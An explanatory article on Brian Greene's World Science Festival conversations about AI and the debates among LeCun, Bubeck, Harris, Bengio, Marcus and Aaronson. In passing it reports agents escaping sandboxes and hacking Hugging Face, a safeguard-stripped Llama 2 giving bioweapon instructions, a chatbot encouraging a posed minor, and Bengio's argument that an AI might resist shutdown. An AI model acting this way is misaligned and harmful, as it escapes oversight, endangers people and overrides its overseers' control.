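# Brian Greene's World Science Festival conversations on artificial intelligence

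## The programmes, their guests and their format

Since 2023 the physicist Brian Greene has interviewed AI researchers, philosophers and critics of the technology in programmes for the World Science Festival, a New York organisation that presents science to the public. The festival posts the recordings on YouTube and its website. The guests have included Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. They disagree about what today's systems can do, and more sharply about what those systems will lead to.

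Greene and his wife, the producer Tracy Day, founded the festival in 2008. It is an annual event with exhibits, panel discussions and performances, according to *Brian Greene*, his profile at the speakers' bureau Lyceum Agency. The festival also releases programmes online through the year, mostly on Fridays. Much of the schedule covers physics, and only a small part covers AI. Of the 18 events listed in the World Science Festival's *Past Events* between late October 2025 and early August 2026, only two name AI in their titles.

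Greene is a professor of physics and mathematics at Columbia University. He works on string theory, which treats elementary particles as tiny vibrating strings, and has written bestsellers such as *The Elegant Universe*. He does not do AI research. In *Are There Problems Beyond the Reach of AI?*, his autumn 2026 World Science Festival interview with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he told Aaronson that "you are far more on the inside than I". He did describe asking AI to take the natural next step from some of his own physics papers. A year or two earlier, as he remembered it, the AI had "come up with some stuff", and by 2026 he could in principle have turned its output into a paper. Most interviewers don't bring even one such trial by someone who knows the field, but it was informal and is much weaker evidence than a measurement.

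### Panels and interviews

The first AI programme was a live panel in a Manhattan theatre on 21 September 2023. Greene's guests were LeCun, Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft Research and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, according to the Gerald W. Lynch Theater's *AI* (2023). The festival put the recording online on 24 November, the date on the World Science Festival's *AI* (2023). In the festival's list of chapters for the video, Greene introduces LeCun after seven and a half minutes and Bubeck only after thirty-seven, so the panel probably began with Greene and LeCun talking alone for most of half an hour. Tickets for a later panel on science were priced from $29 to $99, according to the Gerald W. Lynch Theater's *Fundamental Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

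The other format is a filmed conversation with one guest, occasionally two, usually in an hour-long slot. Some guests have appeared at the festival before. According to the festival's transcript, Greene opened his 2026 interview with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus by counting seven earlier festival programmes with him, and Marcus recalled one in which the guitarist Pat Metheny played with robots. When there is only one guest, no other expert is present to object, so only Greene can challenge the guest's claims.

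How much Greene challenges a guest varies within a single interview. He agreed with Aaronson more often than he objected, but he doubted a comparison of mathematics with chess, saying that people play chess to win and do mathematics to find things out. When they were discussing the open problems that an OpenAI model had solved, he brought up the roughly 3,700 it had failed to solve out of the 4,000 it tried. He also asked whether AI executives who plead for regulation are being self-serving. Greene argues for his own views too, including that company leaders should face criminal liability for disasters.

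Programmes are normally dated by their release, but in this field even a short delay between recording and release can matter. Aaronson (2026) explains in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* that he recorded the 2026 interview at Columbia about a week before sharing it on 31 October. He adds that he and Greene do not discuss OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve, because they spoke two days before it was announced.

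### Two series and one funder

The programmes belong to two series, Big Ideas and Rethinking Reality. The John Templeton Foundation, an American philanthropy with a long interest in questions where science meets philosophy and religion, supports both. Of the AI programmes with a series credit on the festival's site, those from 2023 and 2024 are part of Big Ideas and those from 2026 are part of Rethinking Reality. According to the foundation's *Rethinking Reality*, the newer project runs for three years and is to produce three stage works and 60 live and digital programmes, all 60 hosted by Greene. Its themes include "what it means to be human" in an age of AI, the origin of the universe, free will and the nature of consciousness.

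Those themes recur in the 2026 conversations. Aaronson's begins with mathematics and ends with the question of whether a machine could be conscious. According to the festival's announcement, the Marcus interview, *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"* (2026), covers creativity, purpose in a life without work and who would share in the gains from AI, alongside the technical argument. The foundation probably isn't the reason for this, since Greene's own books had already gone in the same direction. The conversations include fewer benchmark results and less close examination of any one system than a viewer might expect from the guest list.

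### From the first panel to the mathematics of 2026

Two months after the first panel went online, Greene had covered the disagreement among AI specialists only once. In April 2024 he returned to the dangers of AI in *Why a Forefather of AI Fears the Future*, with Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning. Two panels at the festival's live season then discussed how AI would affect particular kinds of work. *The Arts in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) featured the filmmaker Justine Bateman, who has a degree in computer science; the artist and computer scientist Heidi Boisvert; the painter and sculptor Matthew Ritchie; and the novelist Benjamín Labatut, whose *The Maniac* is a fictionalised life of the mathematician John von Neumann.

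The science panel followed two days later, with Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer; Daphne Koller, who runs the drug-discovery company Insitro; and Stephen Wolfram, the creator of the software Mathematica. In *Fundamental Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the festival asked them whether the next breakthrough would come from "an artificial Einstein" or from a person working with one. Horvitz returned alone in August for *Will AI Spark the Next Scientific Revolution?* (2024), on how AI may shape fundamental research. Greene gave a partial answer two years later, when AI was already solving research problems in mathematics. He told Aaronson that physics would take "a little bit longer" because its rules are more fluid.

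Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality and Microsoft's Prime Unifying Scientist, also appeared in the Big Ideas series. The festival promoted his conversation, *Intelligent Thinking about Artificial Intelligence*, as exploring "revolutionary proposals" for understanding AI, using it and keeping it safe.

Aaronson first appeared in *Straight Talk on Quantum Computing* (2024) as an authority on quantum computers, with AI as the second topic. When he returned in October 2026, the whole conversation was about AI, because it had solved problems that he and his colleagues had spent years on.

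| Date | Programme | Guests | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged 21 September 2023, online 24 November 2023 | *AI: Grappling with a New Kind of Intelligence* | Yann LeCun, Sébastien Bubeck, Tristan Harris | What the new AI systems can do and where they may lead |
| 19 April 2024 | *Why a Forefather of AI Fears the Future* | Yoshua Bengio | Possible futures with ever more capable machines |
| 31 May 2024 | *The Arts in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* | Justine Bateman, Heidi Boisvert, Benjamín Labatut, Matthew Ritchie | AI and creative work |
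| 2 June 2024 | *Fundamental Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* | Eric Horvitz, Daphne Koller, Stephen Wolfram | Whether AI will make or assist the next scientific breakthrough |
| 19 July 2024 | Conversation on consciousness | David Chalmers, Anil Seth | What consciousness is and whether a machine could have it |
| 9 August 2024 | *Will AI Spark the Next Scientific Revolution?* | Eric Horvitz | AI in fundamental research |
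| 18 October 2024 | *Straight Talk on Quantum Computing* | Scott Aaronson | The state of quantum computing, and AI |
| 17 April 2026 | *Artificial Utopia? The Future of Humanity in an AI World* | Nick Bostrom | Human life once AI does the work |
| 15 May 2026 | *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"* | Gary Marcus | Whether current AI reasons, and what would |
| Late October 2026 | *Are There Problems Beyond the Reach of AI?* | Scott Aaronson | AI in mathematics, its risks, and consciousness |
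| Date unconfirmed | *Intelligent Thinking about Artificial Intelligence* | Jaron Lanier | Proposals for understanding, using and safeguarding AI |
| Date unconfirmed | Interview on machine consciousness | Rufin VanRullen | Whether a machine could be conscious |

Three of these guests (Bubeck, Horvitz and Lanier) worked at Microsoft when they appeared. Almost none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which make the strongest models of 2026. The closest is Aaronson, who spent two years at OpenAI from 2022.

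AI also comes up in programmes on other subjects. In July 2026, Greene and the physicist Sean Carroll discussed whether AI could be conscious and whether it will transform physics, according to the World Science Festival. In August, the physicist Marcelo Gleiser discussed whether a correct answer from an AI counts as knowledge if nobody can check it, a subject listed in the festival's *Upcoming Programs*.

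More conversations on mathematics may follow. Greene mentioned a conversation with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University to Aaronson, but didn't say whether the festival had filmed it. Buckmaster had a part in one of the year's largest results, on whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI announced its solution 12 hours after an announcement of his. Greene also promised a conversation "shortly" when Aaronson brought up AI's progress on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. AI had then proved only a weaker version, but a proof of the full hypothesis followed in November 2026, so any conversation recorded before that will have dated quickly.

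The festival's descriptions are advertising and should be read with some care, judging by the one full transcript among the 2026 interviews. According to the description of the second Aaronson interview, he explains that anyone who still doubts AI's lead over human mathematicians "is delusional". That word does not appear in the World Science Festival's transcript. Aaronson's closest remark is milder and concerns the future. He says he does not know where people get their confidence that humans will always have something to add.

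### Language models, scaling, AGI and alignment

Most of the conversations focus on large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. It computes its output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps that use billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters.

Training begins with random parameters. The network receives a stretch of text, such as "the apple fell from the", and computes a probability for every fragment that could come next. If the text continues with "tree", and the network gave "tree" a probability *p*, its error is −ln *p*. A probability of 10 per cent means an error of about 2.3, and 90 per cent an error of about 0.1. Gradient descent then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Developers repeat this over trillions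 of fragments. The network learns whatever regularities help it predict, without anyone writing grammar or facts into it, and the guests disagree about how much of the world those regularities capture.

A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so companies train it further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of its replies, and on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Aaronson used this last kind of training to explain why AI has advanced faster in mathematics than in theoretical physics, since mathematics offers self-contained problems with answers that can be checked. When someone uses the model, it typically picks a fragment of text at random according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so the same question can produce different answers.

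Scaling means improving a model by giving it more data, computing power and parameters. The prediction error tends to fall smoothly as these grow together, but it is an average over many fragments, so nobody can tell from its fall which abilities will appear when. Aaronson said he drew his conclusion from GPT-3, an OpenAI model that still struggled with arithmetic. He reasoned that if scale had brought AI that far, more scale would bring it further. Five months before that conversation, the festival's announcement of the Marcus interview described the "just scale it" idea as "quietly being abandoned".

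Developers can also use more computing power while a finished model works on a question, which is easy to confuse with using more to train it. According to Aaronson, OpenAI gave its model three hours for each of the 4,000 mathematics problems, but spent $15 million running 10,000 copies at once on the fluid equations.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. The guests define it differently, and "a person" here could mean an average adult or a leading expert. AI's abilities also develop unevenly. Aaronson discussed AI proofs that solved problems specialists had failed to solve, yet his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, found one of them so badly organised that she needed AI to help her read it. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field.

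Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. Training alone does not ensure this. Predicting text rewards a model for imitating what people wrote, whether or not it is true, and human ratings reward it for replies that people like, which may include flattery or confident mistakes. Aaronson joined OpenAI's alignment team in 2022 to help find a mathematical definition of safe AI. He told Greene that the problem had interested him, but that he did not know how to turn any of it into mathematics.

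## LeCun, Bubeck, Harris and Bengio on what language models can do and how dangerous they are

The World Science Festival's chapter titles for the 2023 recording list the panel's subjects, but not what anyone said about them. LeCun, Bubeck and Harris made their cases publicly at about the same time, in interviews, papers and talks that show how each of them reasoned.

LeCun spoke first, and one of his chapters is titled "Should we model AI on human intelligence?" He considers the human mind a poor standard. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), his published conversation with Google's James Manyika, he argued that evolution fitted it to a narrow range of tasks and that a $30 gadget can beat its owner at chess. He would rather aim first for the abilities of animals, which he thinks understand the physical world and plan much better than current AI does.

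### Why LeCun thinks words are not enough

LeCun set out his case against LLMs at length on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He argued that an LLM never works out its answer in advance because it writes one word at a time. People usually plan before they speak, he said, and much of their thinking does not involve language. For example, they don't need words to imagine a water bottle turned by 90 degrees.

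Fridman objected that a system might need a good internal model of the world in order to predict words well. LeCun replied that text carries too little information to build one, and supported this with a comparison:

- An LLM trains on about 10¹³ word fragments of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through them.
- A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes per second, the child has received 16,000 × 3,600 × 20 million bytes, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁵.

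By this count the child has taken in 58 times as much data as the LLM. The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Fridman pointed out that language is already highly compressed. Each frame of video is nearly identical to the one before, so ordinary software can shrink video a hundredfold with little visible loss, while text shrinks perhaps fivefold. After compression, the child would have taken in about three times as much data as the LLM.

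The figure of 20 megabytes per second may also be too high. In 2006 the neuroscientist Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits per second. That is 2.5 megabytes a second for two eyes, which cuts the original lead to about seven times. People blind from birth receive none of this data and still learn how objects behave, partly through touch. On redundancy, LeCun usually answers that it helps, because a system that learns by prediction needs regularities to find. That is a fair point, but accepting it means giving up the byte count as the measure.

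There is also direct evidence that predicting symbols can produce a model of what the symbols describe. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small LLM-type network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, its next moves fitted the altered board. This refutes the strong claim that next-word prediction cannot yield a world model at all. But Othello has only 64 squares and the moves determine everything on them, so the experiment leaves open how much of a kitchen or a busy road a model can reconstruct from text.

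### What LeCun would build instead

LeCun told Fridman that he and his colleagues had spent about ten years trying the obvious remedy, which is to train a network to predict video. A language model can give a probability to every text fragment in a finite vocabulary, but nobody knows how to do that usefully for every possible video frame. When a camera pans across a room, a system might predict that a wall comes next, but it cannot predict the painting on the wall or the texture of the carpet. Systems trained to reproduce such details did not learn good general features of images.

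LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns an image into a list of numbers called a representation. The same encoder, or a similar one, does this for a damaged copy of the image. A second network predicts the full image's representation from the damaged copy's, and training reduces the error. Because the target is the representation and not the image, the encoder can leave out the carpet's texture. But it could also produce the same numbers for every image, which would make the predictions perfect but the representations useless. Researchers call this collapse, and preventing it is the main difficulty in training a JEPA.

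A world model adds actions. Given the state of the world *s* at time *t* and a possible action *a*, it predicts the next state:

*s*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*s*(*t*), *a*(*t*))

To plan, the system uses the model to predict the outcomes of different sequences of actions, then searches for the sequence whose outcome is closest to the goal. Long plans need several levels of detail, since a person planning a trip to Paris doesn't plan each muscle movement. LeCun proposed a layered version called H-JEPA for this, in which the system learns "hierarchical abstract representations", according to his abstract for the Aspen Center for Physics. In April 2026, however, he told an audience, "Nobody knows how to do hierarchical planning," according to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field* (2026).

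LeCun concedes that some newer systems go beyond the "pure LLM" of his argument. They generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them, which he described to Manyika as a very primitive form of search. Methods that let a model work longer on a problem have weakened his 2024 claim that LLMs "can't really reason", now that AI has proved theorems that specialists could not. His complaint about AI's limits in the physical world has held up better. In the Brown lecture he granted that AI can write code and win mathematical olympiads, but pointed out that we still don't have domestic robots.

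### Bubeck and the "sparks" of general intelligence

Bubeck was far more impressed by GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In March 2023 he and 13 colleagues at Microsoft, including Eric Horvitz, a later festival guest, had published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a study of an early version of the model. They used a definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 psychologists that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning from experience. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early and incomplete AGI.

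Bubeck's chapters include "Asking chatGPT to write a poem", and one of the paper's best-known tests is a poem. The researchers asked GPT-4 to prove that there are infinitely many primes, in a poem where every line rhymes, and it produced a correct proof. Euclid's proof starts by supposing that a finite list contains all the primes. Multiplying them together and adding 1 gives a number that no prime on the list divides, since each leaves a remainder of 1, so the list must be missing a prime. GPT-4's training data certainly included this argument many times, but probably few rhymed versions of it.

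In another test, the researchers asked the model to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams with typed commands. The version they tested handled only text, yet its code produced a crude but recognisable animal. They then removed the horn from the code, changed some of the coordinates and asked the model to put the horn back. It placed the horn on the head, so it had apparently identified which shape was the head.

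The paper also reports failures. Asked for 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, GPT-4 answered 88 instead of 92. It got 58 per cent of sums of this form right when the numbers were single digits. When the researchers had it write out the steps, it got every one right, even with numbers up to 40. They attributed the errors to the way the model produces text one word at a time, which is very close to LeCun's diagnosis. They left open whether the remedy was a new architecture or additions to the existing one.

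Critics, among them Gary Marcus, objected that outsiders could not check any of this against the training data, which OpenAI kept secret. Bubeck's group had not seen all the data either. They assumed that GPT-4 might have been trained on every existing benchmark, so they invented new tasks. But the data could still have included similar tasks, since people have posted TikZ animals online for years. Outsiders could not repeat the experiments on the same model, and Bubeck said in a talk that the unicorns got worse once OpenAI trained the model for safety. Microsoft had also invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. The examples are good evidence that GPT-4 could combine skills in unfamiliar ways, but weak evidence of how reliably it did so, because Bubeck's group chose them and called their own approach "somewhat subjective and informal".

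Another chapter covers how much data a language model needs, which Bubeck was then studying. In June 2023, he and other Microsoft researchers described phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 7 billion fragments of carefully chosen or machine-written text. It solved about half the problems in a standard programming test, roughly as many as the much larger GPT-3.5. If well-chosen text can replace a much larger amount of other text, LeCun's byte count is even less informative.

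Bubeck moved to OpenAI in October 2024. In November 2025, he and others published a collection of cases in which GPT-5 had helped with scientific research. Results in mathematics in 2026 have largely borne out his early optimism, whatever the faults of the 2023 evidence.

### Harris's argument from incentives

Harris wanted the audience to focus more on the companies than on the models. He had been a design ethicist at Google, and the 2020 film *The Social Dilemma* brought his criticism of social media to a wide audience. In March 2023, he and Aza Raskin, his co-founder at the Center for Humane Technology, extended that criticism to language models in a talk called *The A.I. Dilemma*.

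The argument starts with advertising, which earns a social network more money the longer people spend on it. Engineers therefore build ranking systems that maximise attention, and outrage holds attention well. This can make politics angrier even if nobody at the company wants that. A network that chose a calmer feed on its own would lose users to its rivals, so one well-meaning company can change little.

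AI companies compete for market share in much the same way. Suppose two of them could each test a model for another six months. Both might prefer that both wait. But a company that waits alone loses customers to its rival, and one that releases early while its rival waits gains them, so each does better by releasing early whatever the other does. Harris and Raskin's example was Snapchat, which had given its young users a chatbot. Raskin posed as a 13-year-old girl planning a trip with a 31-year-old man, and the chatbot encouraged her.

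This explains much of what happened in 2023, when Microsoft and Google rushed out chatbots that made embarrassing mistakes, but it works less well as a general rule. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it only in March 2023, after months of safety work, because companies also fear scandals and lawsuits. Harris proposes to strengthen those fears through liability and to let companies slow down together. Some of his supporting evidence was weak. He and Raskin opened their talk with a survey finding that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction from a failure to control AI, but only 162 people answered that question.

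The joint discussion included a chapter titled "Is new technology to blame for cultural phenomenon?" LeCun tends to answer no. He told Fridman that people once blamed jazz and comic books for young people's problems, and expected electricity to kill everyone. Those examples don't quite answer Harris's point, because nobody adjusted comic books every hour according to what each child had just read.

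They also disagreed about open models, whose parameters anyone can download. In September 2023 Harris told a closed meeting of senators and technology executives that his engineers had stripped the safeguards from Llama 2, Meta's open model, for only $800, and that it then gave instructions for making a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg replied that such instructions were already on the internet. LeCun, who worked for Zuckerberg, considers secrecy the greater danger, because a few companies with closed systems could come to control what everyone reads. His position also suited Meta's business interests, but the worry about concentrated power is serious, and Harris has come to share it. In a 2025 TED talk Harris described a narrow path between the chaos of handing AI to everyone and the dystopia of leaving it to a few. His organisation has also assisted lawyers for families who are suing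 chatbot companies over the deaths of teenagers.

### LeCun's reply on risk

LeCun does not think AI will escape human control. He expects gradual progress, with systems as clever as a cat long before any as clever as a person, and many groups improving the safeguards along the way. If one system went rogue, he thinks better-behaved systems could stop it. He also denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. He told Fridman that wolves and chimpanzees have that wish because they are social animals, while orangutans lack it despite being almost as smart as people.

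LeCun's favourite comparison is with the jet engine, which engineers made safe through decades of refinement, without a general theory of safety. He told The Hub that asking how to make human-level AI safe today is like asking for safe turbojets in 1930. The comparison holds as long as engineers can detect faults and survive them. It fits less well if an AI system, unlike an engine, behaves differently when it detects a test.

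In October 2026 LeCun told Fortune reporter Emily Forlini that the year's incidents with AI agents did not worry him either (Forlini 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In July, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. A badly designed sandbox explains how the agents got out, but not why they attacked a company once outside. If they did so to complete their task, then doing what they were asked was part of the problem.

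LeCun had called LLMs "intrinsically unsafe" at Brown six months earlier. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he also warned that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous". His calm about extinction therefore depends heavily on his belief that LLMs will remain limited, and they have already exceeded some of the limits he predicted.

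### Bengio's new species

Bengio, LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, and LeCun is now the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about the dangers of AI. Bengio changed his mind in January 2023. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI and a Safer Path*, he recalled trying out ChatGPT while his grandson played beside him and realising that AI was advancing faster than he had anticipated.

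DesPardes' *Why a Forefather of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Fears the Future* quotes Bengio's 2024 interview with Greene, in which he compared future AI to "a new species" that could exceed human intelligence and urged great care before anyone creates it. The journalist Garrison Lovely explains the comparison by noting that human-level AI could improve itself, and that humans have driven hundreds of other species extinct, largely by accident, with most of them in the way of something people wanted.

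LeCun answers that AI is "not going to be a species" and will have no evolved drive to compete. But Bengio's argument doesn't require such a drive. He told a World Economic Forum podcast that developers don't write an AI's behaviour line by line. They train it, as one might raise a tiger cub without knowing what kind of adult it will become. They will also want to shut down old systems and replace them. A system that is switched off can no longer pursue its goal, so almost any goal gives it a reason to resist, even if nobody built in a survival instinct. This is the main disagreement between the two men, and Bengio has the stronger argument. LeCun shows that intelligence need not bring an urge to dominate, but he leaves open whether an AI could resist shutdown as a means to some other end.

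Bengio also fears that someone will do it on purpose. In *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on why AI labs are playing dice*, he said that building superior machines attached to "what they want" should be a crime, like cloning humans. He also shares Harris's concern about incentives. The commentator Taylor Owen notes that Bengio's worry extends to academic laboratories, where most work aims to make AI more powerful and little aims to make it safer. Bengio signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He then led an international scientific report on AI safety, which brought together 75 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN, according to TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*.

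### AMI Labs and Scientist AI

Both men have since moved from arguing to building. LeCun told Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta (Cristian Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026), and he was still using the comparison with a four-year-old in July 2026. His company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion (Tech Times, *Yann LeCun World Models Bet*, 2026), but its world models are at an early stage. In October 2026 he and Randall Balestriero released a study claiming that a small model trained on good data forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size (Julien Cadot, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, 2026). That would support LeCun's view that good data matters, though such a model is still some way from a machine that can act in the world. He told the Brown audience that within five years researchers might, at best, be convinced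 that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop what he calls Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. One part would form theories about the world from data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. At Davos in January 2026 he described training such a system to make honest predictions without favouring any outcome, according to Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026). The system could then act as a guardrail for other AI by estimating, before an agent took a step, the probability that the step would cause harm. Ordinary software would block the step if that probability was above a set limit.

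Despite their public quarrel, LeCun and Bengio both regard present LLM agents as unsafe, and both want a model that predicts the consequences of actions. LeCun would give that model goals and make the guardrails part of what it optimises, so that it would not "knowingly" do anything dangerous. But a planner that searches hard for the best score will also find any action whose harm its model fails to predict. Bengio avoids this by leaving out the goals, which seems more cautious while nobody knows how to specify them. His guardrail could still miss the same harms if its predictions were wrong, and anyone could turn a good enough predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some aim and carrying out the answer.

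## Marcus and Aaronson on whether AI reasons, and on its risks

Gary Marcus and Scott Aaronson spoke to Greene about six months apart and gave nearly opposite accounts of AI. Marcus has criticised neural networks since the 1990s and thinks they still cannot reason abstractly. Aaronson thinks AI has gone well past the limits that such critics said it would hit. Their disagreement is easier to judge than LeCun's with Bengio, because much of the evidence is mathematics that a computer can check.

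### Marcus on scaling and the harness

Greene began by asking whether scaling was reaching its limit. According to the World Science Festival's transcript, Marcus replied that "we're already moving away from scaling". He credits most recent progress to the harness, the ordinary software around a language model that calls it, runs code for it and checks its output. A harness uses loops, conditional statements and Python programs, which Marcus counts as symbolic AI, the older tradition of writing explicit rules for a computer to follow. He thinks AI companies have quietly adopted the neurosymbolic approach he has recommended for decades, in which a neural network recognises patterns and rules do the abstract work. He said the most impressive product he had seen was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which he calls neurosymbolic because of its harness.

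Marcus's confidence goes back to an experiment that he considers his most important work, published in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998). He trained a small network, with ten input units, ten hidden units and ten output units, to copy ten-digit binary numbers. When he trained it on all 1,024 possible numbers, it copied them correctly. He then trained it only on the even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. When he gave it ten 1s, it returned nine 1s and a 0. Marcus mixed up odd and even numbers when he described the experiment to Greene, so the description here follows the paper.

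People who see a few such examples usually guess that they should copy the whole number. The network's answer follows from the rule that adjusts its connections after each example:

*change in weight* = *learning rate* × *error signal* × *activation of the sending unit*

The last input unit was 0 in every training example, so its connections never changed from their random starting values. The last output unit always had 0 as its target, so it learned to produce 0 whatever the input. The other nine output units learned to copy, but the weights leading into an output unit depend only on that unit's own error, so this did not help the tenth. Extra hidden units and layers made no difference. Marcus granted that the network's guess was reasonable given its training examples, but argued that people guess differently.

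Marcus told Greene that this limit is "still true today", which goes further than the paper. In 1998 he confined his claim to two designs of the time and suggested that a different architecture might avoid the problem. Today's LLMs use a different one, the transformer, which applies the same weights at every position in a text, so copying learned in one place works in others. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of these models that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it, even in random sequences. Marcus's second network, trained on sentences like "a rose is a rose", could not complete "a blicket is a", but a current LLM can, partly because it builds the invented word from familiar fragments. The experiment is therefore no longer good evidence that networks do worse on problems unlike their training data, though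 they may still do so.

### The Tower of Hanoi and hallucination

Marcus's more recent evidence is *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They tested reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to write out their working before they answer. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Marcus said "seven pegs" when he meant discs.

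A stack of *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The models solved small stacks but failed completely on large ones, even when the researchers gave them the algorithm. Marcus concluded that much of the models' apparent reasoning is memorisation, since a child who learns the method with seven discs can easily use it with eight.

Alex Lawsen replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which began as a joke and listed Claude as an author. He argued that a full list of moves could exceed the models' output limits, and that the models did well when he asked for a program to print the moves instead. He also pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues later repeated the tests. The models solved very large river-crossing puzzles when these were solvable,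 but still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could work in stages.

The sudden failure is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a model has the same small chance of error on every move, each extra disc roughly squares its chance of finishing. A model that succeeds 80 per cent of the time with seven discs would succeed 64 per cent of the time with eight and only 17 per cent with ten, without any change in its method. A child making 255 moves would probably make a mistake too. Marcus can cite a later result as support, though. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. Their software gave the LLM the strategy, asked it for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote.

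Marcus also regards hallucination, the confident statement of something false, as a lasting result of statistical guessing. ChatGPT described his friend Harry Shearer, an American actor, as British. That was a decent guess about an entertainer with his sort of career, but easy to correct from Wikipedia. Greene recalled that ChatGPT had told him he was married to the opera singer Renée Fleming, and suggested that such mistakes would become too rare to matter. "That's just not happening," Marcus replied. He cited a 92 per cent honesty figure for Claude, which he read as an 8 per cent error rate.

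Greene asked what the figure had been two years earlier, and Marcus did not know offhand. A single figure cannot show whether the errors are levelling off or still falling. Marcus expects them to persist because he thinks more data helps a model where it can imitate that data, but not where it has to draw its own inference.

### The mathematics of 2026

Greene offered Marcus a counterexample from his own research. He had treated ChatGPT like a graduate student and, with some guidance, got it close to the result of his paper on universes with extra dimensions within half an hour. Marcus replied that Greene had been there to steer it, and said he had "not seen a lot of good results" on autonomous discovery. The festival released the interview on 15 May 2026. OpenAI announced an autonomous discovery five days later, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling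 to AI* (2026).

It concerned a question that the mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946. Given *n* points in a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Points spaced one unit apart in a row give *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid with a spacing of 1/5 gives many more, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Each point away from the edge has 12 others one unit from it, which makes almost 6*n* pairs in a large grid. Finer grids give more, though the gain grows very slowly, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

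An internal OpenAI model found one that does. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) confirms that the disproof came from a test of an unreleased model. Aaronson told Greene that the disproof used a fairly obscure part of algebraic number theory that experts on the problem would not have known.

On 6 October OpenAI released far more. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports a total of 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of just over 9 per cent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the three hours per problem that Aaronson mentioned as the average ChatGPT Pro computing time for a successful result, so it was not a time limit.

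The 372 also include partial answers. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63 per cent as full solutions and another 27 per cent as solutions of special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6 per cent of the problems attempted. Aaronson said he would love to have that success rate himself "at problems of this magnitude".

For Aaronson, the "crown jewel" was a proof of the unique games conjecture, which his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on since before they met. The conjecture concerns a network of points that each need one of *k* colours, where every link has a rule by which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by trying each colour at one point and following the links.

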